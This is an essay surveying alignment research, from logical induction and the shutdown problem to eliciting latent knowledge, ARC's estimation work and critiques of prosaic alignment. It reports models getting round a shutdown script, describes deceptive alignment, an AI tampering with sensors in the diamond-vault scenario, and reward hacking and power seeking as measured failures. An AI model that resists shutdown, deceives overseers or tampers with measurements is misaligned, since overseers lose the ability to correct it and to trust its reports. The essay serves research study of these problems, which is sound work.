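Suppose a long calculation prints an even number every day, but nobody can prove this for any given day until years later. If a market keeps selling shares in "today's number is even" at 60 cents, a trader who has noticed the pattern can repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect a dollar, earning 40 cents each time without limit. An unexploitable market must therefore raise its price towards a dollar before the proofs arrive. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the same argument for every pattern in logic that a program can identify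 in polynomial time.

Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that a program can compute such prices. Their single criterion also turned out to imply several items on their list of things a good reasoner should do under logical uncertainty. A theorist can show this kind of tractability without an experiment. The problem came from a theory-first agenda, and no company was waiting for the answer.

The solution is a long way from any real system, though. The program is far too slow to use, and its guarantee applies only in the long run. A lemma in *Logical Induction* implies that changing finitely many of a logical inductor's prices still leaves a logical inductor. A market could therefore be wrong about everything for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor, so the guarantee is little help to people who need a system to be right the first time. The follow-up work that MIRI's *2020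 updates and strategy* (2020) highlights is also theoretical, such as an essay by Abram Demski on the change of perspective he saw in the result.

### An agent that lets people switch it off

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to build an agent that would not resist correction. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted the agent to tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. They also wanted it to tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and to preserve the programmers' control as the system changes.

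An agent with an ordinary goal has a reason to resist being shut down, because it will usually achieve less once it is off. Rewarding it for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button doesn't solve this. If the reward is too small, the agent will still block the button, and if it is too large, the agent will press the button itself.

Armstrong's idea of utility indifference sets the reward exactly in between. Suppose the agent expects a value of *N* from its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and *S* from shutting down if somebody does. On a press, it also receives *N* − *S* in compensation. If the chance of a press is *p*, its expected total is

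(1 − *p*) × *N* + *p* × (*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*.

The chance of a press has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by making one more or less likely.

The same cancellation causes problems because it makes the agent plan as though nobody will ever press the button. The agent therefore won't use any resources to repair a broken button or to make sure that the programs it writes will shut down too. It may even have an incentive to get the button pressed at certain times. Suppose its normal goal will yield 20 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so *N* is 10. If the agent can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. *N* then rises to 20, and so does the agent's expected total. Soares and his co-authors found no proposal that met all their conditions, and left the problem open.

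Nine years later the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that helps explain why it is so hard. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

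Thorstad questions the assumption about interference using the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing in its mouth but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop once somebody has asked it to. Thornley instead proposes removing the preference that triggers the theorem, so that agents prefer some ways of spending a run to others of the same length but have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one.

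In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to move around a grid, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. An agent therefore does best by varying the length at random and performing well at each length. The agents learnt to do both.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues then trained two 8-billion-parameter language models this way and put them in an unfamiliar situation where they could pay to influence when they would be shut down.

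| | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | Llama 3.1 before | Llama 3.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Nobody should rely on a system that interferes with its own shutdown three times in ten, but the training clearly carried over to a case it had not covered. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance too much. Cullen and colleagues' game-playing agents in fact scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward. But *Towards Shutdownable Agents* defines usefulness as how well an agent pursues its goal given the length of the run. That measure leaves out what people lose when an agent is indifferent to stopping early.

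Other researchers have tested finished models. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

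The models may have resisted shutdown only because they were trying to finish the task. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the prompt explained that they could comply by asking for the next problem as usual. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The results are therefore weak evidence that a system would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

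They do show that a problem stated for idealised agents in 2015 had become testable a decade later. Researchers still connect the original problem to the tests. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), which describes how to turn any record of an agent's behaviour into a shutdown test, cites *Corrigibility*, Thornley's work and the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. Somebody would probably have tested this without the theory, since any firm that lets an agent run a computer needs it to stop on command. The theory deserves more credit for the trained agents, because their unusual reward makes little sense without the argument about preferences behind it.

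### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI, the ideal agent that MIRI used as a starting point, stands outside its environment and acts on it through a fixed channel. A real agent is part of its environment and made of the same materials. In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant grouped the resulting puzzles under the name "embedded agency". They asked how an agent should choose when its own choice is among the facts it reasons about, how it can model a world too large for it to represent in full, how it can trust a successor more capable than itself, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it.

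MIRI named two frameworks as its most interesting public work of 2020, and both deal with parts of this. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning has no good way to handle that case, since evidence can only shift belief among the hypotheses the reasoner already has.

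It is hard to say whether embedded agency has stalled. Work on logical induction had a list of properties to aim for, so people could tell when they had a solution. Nobody wrote such a list for embedded agency as a whole, so a new framework can be an advance without bringing a solution closer. Embedded agency does well on origin and badly on tractability, and it has produced concepts far more readily than experiments.

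The puzzle about an agent's parts had a more eventful history because it also arises in neural networks. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors including Garrabrant, starts from the fact that training searches for a network that scores well. That network may itself search for plans that achieve some goal, which may not be the goal the developers were rewarding. A network that understood its situation might behave well during training so that training wouldn't change its goal, then stop behaving well once it was deployed. The paper called this deceptive alignment.

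"Risks from Learned Optimization" is hard to assign to either prosaic alignment or theory-first research. It has no experiments, and MIRI recommended it to donors in 2019 as an introduction to the institute's kind of research. But its argument is about machine learning and starts from ordinary training, and Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote it, surveyed eleven proposals for prosaic alignment as his largest project the next year. The paper counts for both approaches because it combines the prosaic assumption about systems with the theorist's habit of beginning on paper. Later experiments that grew out of it studied game-playing agents that kept their skills in new levels but pursued the wrong goal (2022), and language models whose planted hidden behaviour survived safety training (2024).

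### The diamond in the vault

ARC's first published worst-case research, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), focuses on a single problem. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. As in Christiano's earlier story about human feedback, the system chooses actions by how much people like the predicted video, so it might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

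The system must have taken the tampering into account to predict the picture correctly. So the developers would like to add a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal work to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would then do equally well:

- The direct translator finds out what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
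- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe.

They disagree only when people are fooled, and nobody can supply correct answers for those cases. If the training answers include a few human errors, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the videos. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so training favours the direct translator, which is the honest reporter.

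Christiano and his co-authors reject the proposal because of a third reporter, which imitates an exceptionally thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter gives the same answers as the direct translator on every training example. But later the AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The observer would miss this, so the reporter would output that the diamond was safe.

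The next proposals gave people AI assistance and then better models of the world, and they eventually ran into the problem that MIRI had called ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. They also invited outsiders to try. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one group of entries that would reward a reporter for being sensitive to what is really happening. If two worlds produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and has been stolen in the other, where the camera was hacked, the human simulator has to give the same answer for both.

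No entry provided a method that works in the worst case, and the problem is still open in 2026. It has been less tractable than its inventors wrote that they hoped. Its origin is better documented than that of almost any other problem in the field. The report shows each step from the worst-case standard to the problem, and EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from a group that experiments on language models, credits Christiano and ARC with identifying it.

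### Looking for the answer inside a model

Experimenters took up ELK by dropping the requirement that a method never fail, which no proposal had met. They asked instead how often they could read a model's knowledge from its internal activity.

In 2022 Collin Burns, who later led OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, and three colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, is the one that Anthropic's agents built on in 2026. It takes each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no", and records the model's internal activity both times. It then looks for a way to turn that activity into probabilities that behave like probabilities of truth. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the first version and *q* the probability it assigns to the second, training minimises

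(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rules out answering 50% to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model, and it stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly.

But truth isn't the only thing that comes in consistent opposites. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that the search could settle on whichever opposite was most prominent, such as which of two random words they had added to the text. If the prompt mentioned a character's opinion, the search could find that opinion instead of the truth, which is close to the human simulator. The theorists had predicted this kind of failure, and the experiment showed that it is easy to cause.

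EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2023) provided a way to measure the difference between what a model has learnt and what it outputs. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. They fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal activity on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The best classifier recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful cases, and 75% when Bob's questions were harder than any it had been fitted on. These results are encouraging, but the case is artificial. The models had learnt the correct answers and a simple rule for when to hide them, and a system that misleads people for its own ends may not separate the two so clearly.

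Redwood Research, a non-profit, built a test closer to the vault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an event has happened. Sometimes every measurement is positive only because someone has tampered with them, and the task is to identify those cases without trustworthy labels for them. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

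ELK has been the most fruitful of the problems that began with the worst-case standard. Within two years of the report, experimenters had a method, a clear demonstration of how it goes wrong, and tests that others could improve on. To get there, they needed capable language models and had to give up the worst-case standard. The standard still helped researchers find the question, because someone content with typical cases could have trained a reporter on easy questions, seen it do well and never thought of the human simulator.

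### Explaining a network without running it

ARC continued working on theory, and since 2022 it has tried to work out what a complete explanation of a neural network's behaviour would be, in a form that a computer can use even if no person can read it. It first called these explanations "heuristic arguments" because they rest on reasonable but unproven assumptions, for example that two quantities are independent until someone finds a connection.

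ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a specific goal for this work. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behavior by running it on many random inputs. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that an algorithm can do at least as well, with the same amount of computation, by reasoning from the network's structure. The algorithm may need a short piece of advice about that structure, which ARC hopes to collect during training.

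The purpose of this is to estimate the chance of rare disasters. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions occur together, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each with about a million inputs, three million in all, and multiply the results.

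ARC has no formal definition of reasoning from structure. Its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's kind of estimator would count those hundred outputs but keep its estimate at 0 for the remaining inputs until it was given an explanation of why the network outputs 1. This is sensible for a model that might behave well on exactly the inputs people test, though it seems perverse for most purposes.

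The main result so far appeared in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues. They studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages and variances of the units in the first layer, how the units vary together, and how far their distributions depart from a bell curve. It then uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer, and continues to the output without ever running the network.

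For a network of width *n* and a small enough error ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while the new algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε². In tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across computation budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. They did particularly well on rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events a hundred times rarer than 1 in *N*, using roughly the computation that sampling needs for *N* inputs.

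These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had tuned them for the hardware. A more serious limitation is that the networks were untrained, with random weights, and training builds in particular connections that the algorithm would ignore. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the inductive step, and expects that step to be much harder.

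The evidence from trained networks is limited and mixed. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained. Its researchers had earlier tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods using the models' internals did better than plain sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that treated the models as black boxes.

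Lakatos complained that Carnap set out to explain scientific evidence and ended up studying urns. ARC's work has narrowed in a similar way, from finding out whether a diamond is still in its vault to estimating the average output of random networks, which perform no task. But ARC can explain how the simple case is supposed to lead back to the hard one, and it has published a standard for judging whether it does. It wrote down the aim of beating sampling in 2025, when its proof for random networks was only a sketch, and had a full proof and an implementation the following year. The easiest case has therefore clearly proved tractable. Progress on the problem can now be scored, and ARC has opened a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on its algorithms.

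The rest of the plan is much vaguer. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, speaking for himself, writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into useful advice. He thinks simple examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find any would be a "huge red flag". Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to notice when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, such as when a vault looks safe because a camera was hacked. Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Experimenters are ahead here, at least in a toy setting. In the work on Alice and Bob, a detector of unusual internal activity picked out the untruthful cases with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

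### What MIRI and ARC made of their own work

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus only from 2013 to early 2017. MIRI then moved much of its effort to new directions, which it mostly kept private. In MIRI's 2020 update, Soares wrote that this newer work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether the fault lay in how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

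The private project aimed to build practical foundations for AI that would not depend on machine learning by gradient descent. Its failure is therefore evidence against trying to replace current methods in time, which supports the prosaic assumption, but it is much weaker evidence about whether to start with theory. It does not show that logical induction or embedded agency failed, and MIRI continued to work on both. Soares also gave the project's slow progress as a reason for stopping, given how soon AGI might arrive, and that does count against starting so far from practice.

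Although MIRI judged that its theory-first research had not succeeded, the same update says that its leaders were as pessimistic as before about most other proposals. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that the alignment field as a whole was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI turned to policy and public communication, hoping to get governments to stop the development of such systems.

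Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, is more hopeful, but in *Returning to ARC* he gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He expects ARC's next few years to reduce the total risk by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

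Christiano, who did most to establish the worst-case standard, presents ARC's approach as a backup and recommends that most researchers do something else. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single alternative if they do. He also criticises his 2016 post on prosaic AI for concentrating too much on new methods and underrating scientific understanding, which he now thinks should be the large majority of alignment work.

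Christiano expects that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. He and his co-authors were also optimistic about making progress on ELK within a year, and that year passed without a solution. But in 2021 they could judge a proposal only by trying to imagine how it would fail, whereas ARC can test whether an estimate of a trained network's behaviour beats sampling.

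## The objection that prosaic problems are tractable because they omit the danger

Anthropic's agents made rapid progress on weak-to-strong supervision in five days, while nobody has solved ELK in its original form in nearly five years. Critics of prosaic research think they can explain such contrasts. Their argument has three steps:

1. Researchers can make progress by experiment only where somebody can check the answers.
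2. The danger lies where nobody can check them, because the work is beyond human judgement or because the system is misleading its overseers.
3. Success on problems of the first kind is therefore weak evidence that anyone can deal with the danger.

Even if the first two steps are true, the third doesn't necessarily follow. In sandwiching and weak-to-strong supervision, experimenters know the right answers but hide them from the supervisor, so they can study a supervisor who can't check the answers and still score the result. The argument depends on whether such results carry over to systems that nobody can check. There is reason to doubt that they do, because Engels and colleagues estimated low success rates at large gaps in ability, and an idea that worked on small models failed on Claude Sonnet 4. The critics give more specific reasons, which differ from one critic to another.

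### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

In 2018 Yudkowsky published his doubts about amplification with Christiano's replies. His general complaint was that Christiano's answer to one difficulty tended to make another worse. He couldn't see any version of the scheme in which everything worked at once.

One of Yudkowsky's objections was that a system made of well-meaning parts can still do harm. He imagined good people who pass symbols around by fixed rules and together run a program that none of them understands. Their goodness has no effect on the program, because none of them can tell which symbols contribute to harm. In Christiano's scheme, as Yudkowsky understood it, each helper would work for at most a day. He asked how helpers who could barely learn algebra in a day could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives.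 He suspected they would have to run an AI they didn't understand.

A related difficulty is that experiments can measure whether a system does its task, but the danger is in whatever else it does that nobody thought to look for. Suppose people want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether it does, and they can train a system on the result. It is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X is the intended task.

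An exact imitation of a good person would have no such extras, and Yudkowsky said this idea was why he remained excited about Christiano's thinking. But he thought exact imitation would take a dangerously powerful AI. It is harder to build a Go program that plays just like a particular master than one that beats him. A less exact imitation that only fools human inspectors offers no protection against anything they can't see.

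Christiano accepted most of these difficulties and agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He thought a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong thing, so he wanted to start with weak agents that didn't do this, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. He did not claim that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. To catch hidden extras, he would need a stronger overseer with some view of the weaker agent's reasoning, and a way to find situations where an agent would behave badly. He called both problems hard, and said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

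Christiano also countered that MIRI's work on decision theory and logical uncertainty would run into the same difficulties later, so it looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". This is a fair answer to anyone who uses the objection to recommend theory, because a flaw in amplification doesn't make another approach better at finding hidden extras. Yudkowsky had himself said that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that worked to align an AGI, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

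Yudkowsky claimed that imitating people well enough to preserve their intelligence and goodness was a "pretty huge ask". Christiano later argued that progress in language models had made this claim look much worse than it did in 2018. Models trained on human text now imitate people well in many respects without being superintelligent. But the imitation isn't exact, so the worry about what inspectors can't see still applies.

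### Whether people can split up hard problems

Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2018 that they could settle part of their disagreement by experiment, and the research organisation Ought ran one. Participants each worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for about five minutes, wrote their thoughts in a shared document and passed it on. One participant told the alignment researcher John Wentworth that people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until eventually someone would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle alone.

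Wentworth wrote in 2022 that he had expected this, and that anyone who had worked in a company with more than a dozen people would have too. He warned readers that the post was a deliberately uncharitable account of his intuitions. Assembly lines show that people can split some problems, but he argued that solving alignment through amplification requires people to be able to split every subproblem, so a single one they can't split would be enough to ruin the plan.

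Rohin Shah replied that groups regularly achieve more than individuals, and that a team of identical AI agents would have less office politics. Wei Dai pointed out that economists usually attribute firms' inefficiencies to conflicts of interest, which copies of one agent wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that good intentions would not be enough. In a huge tree of helpers, some will send up a false but very persuasive message, and those above will believe it and pass it on. The messages that reach the top will therefore be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true.

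He also expected sandwiching to disappoint. He argued that a business owner who hires a lawyer usually gets a worse contract than an owner who knows the law, although people have had centuries to solve this problem. Bowman and colleagues' results partly support him, because even the combined votes of their assisted participants scored 12 points below the experts on MMLU. One commenter objected that sandwiching tests any method of getting good work out of a model, so a disappointing result needn't count against splitting problems in particular.

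Wentworth's version of the objection is unusual because he made predictions that experiments could contradict. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that prosaic researchers choose easy problems, because amplification, Christiano's leading proposal for aligning systems built by machine learning, turned out to be hard in a simple test with human volunteers. According to Wentworth, Christiano said in 2019 that he would fall back on more foundational research if the tests failed, and by 2022 Christiano had basically moved on to it.

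### Plans that miss the hard part

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares reviewed about a dozen proposals and complained that most of them avoided the central difficulty. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it was trained on but its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people went on to invent birth control. Much of what humans can now do came from culture rather than genes, too quickly for selection to correct what they wanted. An AI might likewise gain abilities by some route other than training, and its developers might be unable to correct it by training.

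He applied this to ELK. Suppose developers have a tool that reads what a system knows. It may work well until the system invents new concepts, just as a scientist who can decode an animal's vision might be unable to decode its thoughts if it began doing abstract mathematics. A tool that improves fast enough to keep up is itself a very capable system, so the developers have to make sure that it reports honestly.

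ELK came from Christiano's worst-case standard, so this version of the objection doesn't separate prosaic work from theory. Soares didn't think theory was succeeding either. He counted a few researchers supported by MIRI, including Garrabrant and Kosoy, among those tackling the hard part, but he expected such work to take a century at the past decade's rate. He judged alignment "normally hard" and thought it was neglected because most researchers were working on something else.

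Some people told Soares that if he was right, they would find out when language models proved unexpectedly hard to align. He replied that his view doesn't predict much more warning than people already have. This makes experiments on current models a poor test of it. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a sharp left turn, and thinks there is a 90% chance that today's models will be easy to train into good behaviour if one is coming and a 95% chance if one isn't. Seeing well-behaved models should lower the 50% only to about 49%. Soares also can't expect to persuade many doubters with evidence available before a sharp left turn. Lakatos would have objected to a theory this hard to refute, though it could still be true.

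In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano separated two claims that he thought Yudkowsky had conflated. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He conceded that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build AGI. The history of debate is an example of the early learning he meant. Barnes's experiments exposed the obfuscated arguments problem when only a research project was at stake, and theorists then had years to work on it.

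One reader of Yudkowsky's list proposed extending this into deployment. Developers would gradually raise the stakes, the length of tasks and the system's independence, and use each system to help supervise the next. This is a good plan if abilities grow in small steps, but a sharp left turn would be a large step. The plan therefore assumes that Soares is wrong on the point in dispute, and anyone who rejects the plan because of the left turn assumes that he is right.

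### Whether early AI systems could do the work

Defenders of prosaic work also reply that researchers only have to align systems good enough to help with the hardest problems, rather than solve those problems themselves. Jan Leike argued for something like this in March 2022, calling it an "MVP for alignment", from the software industry's term "minimum viable product".

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raises two doubts about using AI to help with alignment research. A tool that helps with alignment will probably speed up capability research too, and some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, a point the essay takes from Soares. Together, these problems could lead to dangerous systems being built before alignment is solved. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work, of which four can't be shortened, and AI assistants do the rest ten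 times faster. Alignment then takes 4.6 years. If building dangerous systems would also have taken ten years, and the assistants make all of that work three times faster, those systems arrive in 3.3 years. The essay allows that such a tool could still do more good than harm, depending on what the subproblems of alignment are like.

The objection applies to this answer too. If people can't judge an assistant's alignment research, they are again supervising work they can't check. The assistant helps most with research whose results are easy to verify.

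### Capability research under another name

A separate charge is that prosaic researchers are making AI more capable and calling it safety. Soares feared that some newcomers to the field were doing "capabilities work with a thin veneer of alignment research". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested a related claim about benchmarks in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.
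2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the weighting along which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A figure of 100% means the same order, and −100% the reverse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
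|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; intended for oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
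| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a company could make a larger model, score higher on the first four benchmarks and advertise this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They conclude that methods for scalable oversight tend to be repackaged ways of getting better answers, and say that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work on raising mathematics scores.

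The correlations support the complaint about advertising better than the conclusion about oversight, because they describe how different models rank on a set of questions. Bowman and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and asked how much it helped people who couldn't answer QuALITY questions on their own. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction about the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are. The score mostly tracks accuracy across models, but they accept that it may isolate a real difference when researchers compare techniques on one model.

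Their charge fits some experiments. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, for example, a weak critic seemed to help mainly by giving a stronger model another try. Weak-to-strong supervision succeeds when it gets better answers from a model, so a useful method will nearly always look like a capability gain too. That isn't a reason to reject the method, because a supervisor has to bring out what a model knows in order to use that knowledge to catch mistakes. But researchers who claim a safety benefit should show what their method adds beyond making the model more capable.

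Ren and colleagues set out intuitive arguments for and against each line of research but call such arguments an unreliable guide, so their paper doesn't support the theorists. They recommend measuring instead, though they add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

### Whether resistance to experiment shows depth

Someone persuaded by the objection may also conclude that a problem is deep because nobody can run an experiment on it. One commenter on alignment research illustrated this mistake with an example from software. A programmer building a booking calendar decides that every user must always be able to see it, and that it must always match the company's records. This reduces her task to the CAP problem, named after a theorem that no network of computers can guarantee both when connections between them fail. She could spend years on it, but she would do better to work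 on the smaller problems her users have.

Problems can be hard to make progress on for reasons that don't show how much they matter. ELK was hard partly because it demanded a method that never fails. Researchers couldn't test the shutdown problem until systems were capable enough, and it was still a deep problem once they were. Embedded agency still has no agreed standard for what counts as a solution.

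Proofs that whole families of methods must fail are a better sign that a problem is deep. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay by Dearnaley, discusses P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mathematicians haven't settled it in 55 years, but they have ruled out three approaches. Thornley's theorem about shutdown is one of the few results of this kind in alignment, and it depends on assumptions that Thorstad disputes.

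### Ten alignment failures in August 2026

The most direct recent evidence about tractable problems comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner published in August 2026. In the study, AI agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the small model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

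Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps scores 43%, though its ordinary average is 63%.

| Failure | Gap closed by the best method |
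|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception: stating what the model privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks: complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination: claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
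| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and on almost every failure they did better in open-ended conversations where an auditing tool tried to provoke bad behaviour. For power seeking and reward hacking, the unseen benchmark came from MACHIAVELLI, on which Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse, so it is hard to attribute the gains on those two failures to general capability.

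Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method had beaten the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

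In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the combined gap on all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is closer to the case that matters, in which a weaker system helps align its successor. But the 65% was measured on the audit whose scores Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and it covers only those ten failures.

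Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks can measure them, unlike scalable oversight and ELK. The study therefore confirms the first step of the objection, since progress came quickly where somebody could check the answers. It provides less support for the last step, because the agents' methods carried over to tests and models they had not worked on. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise, which suggests variety in the tests matters.

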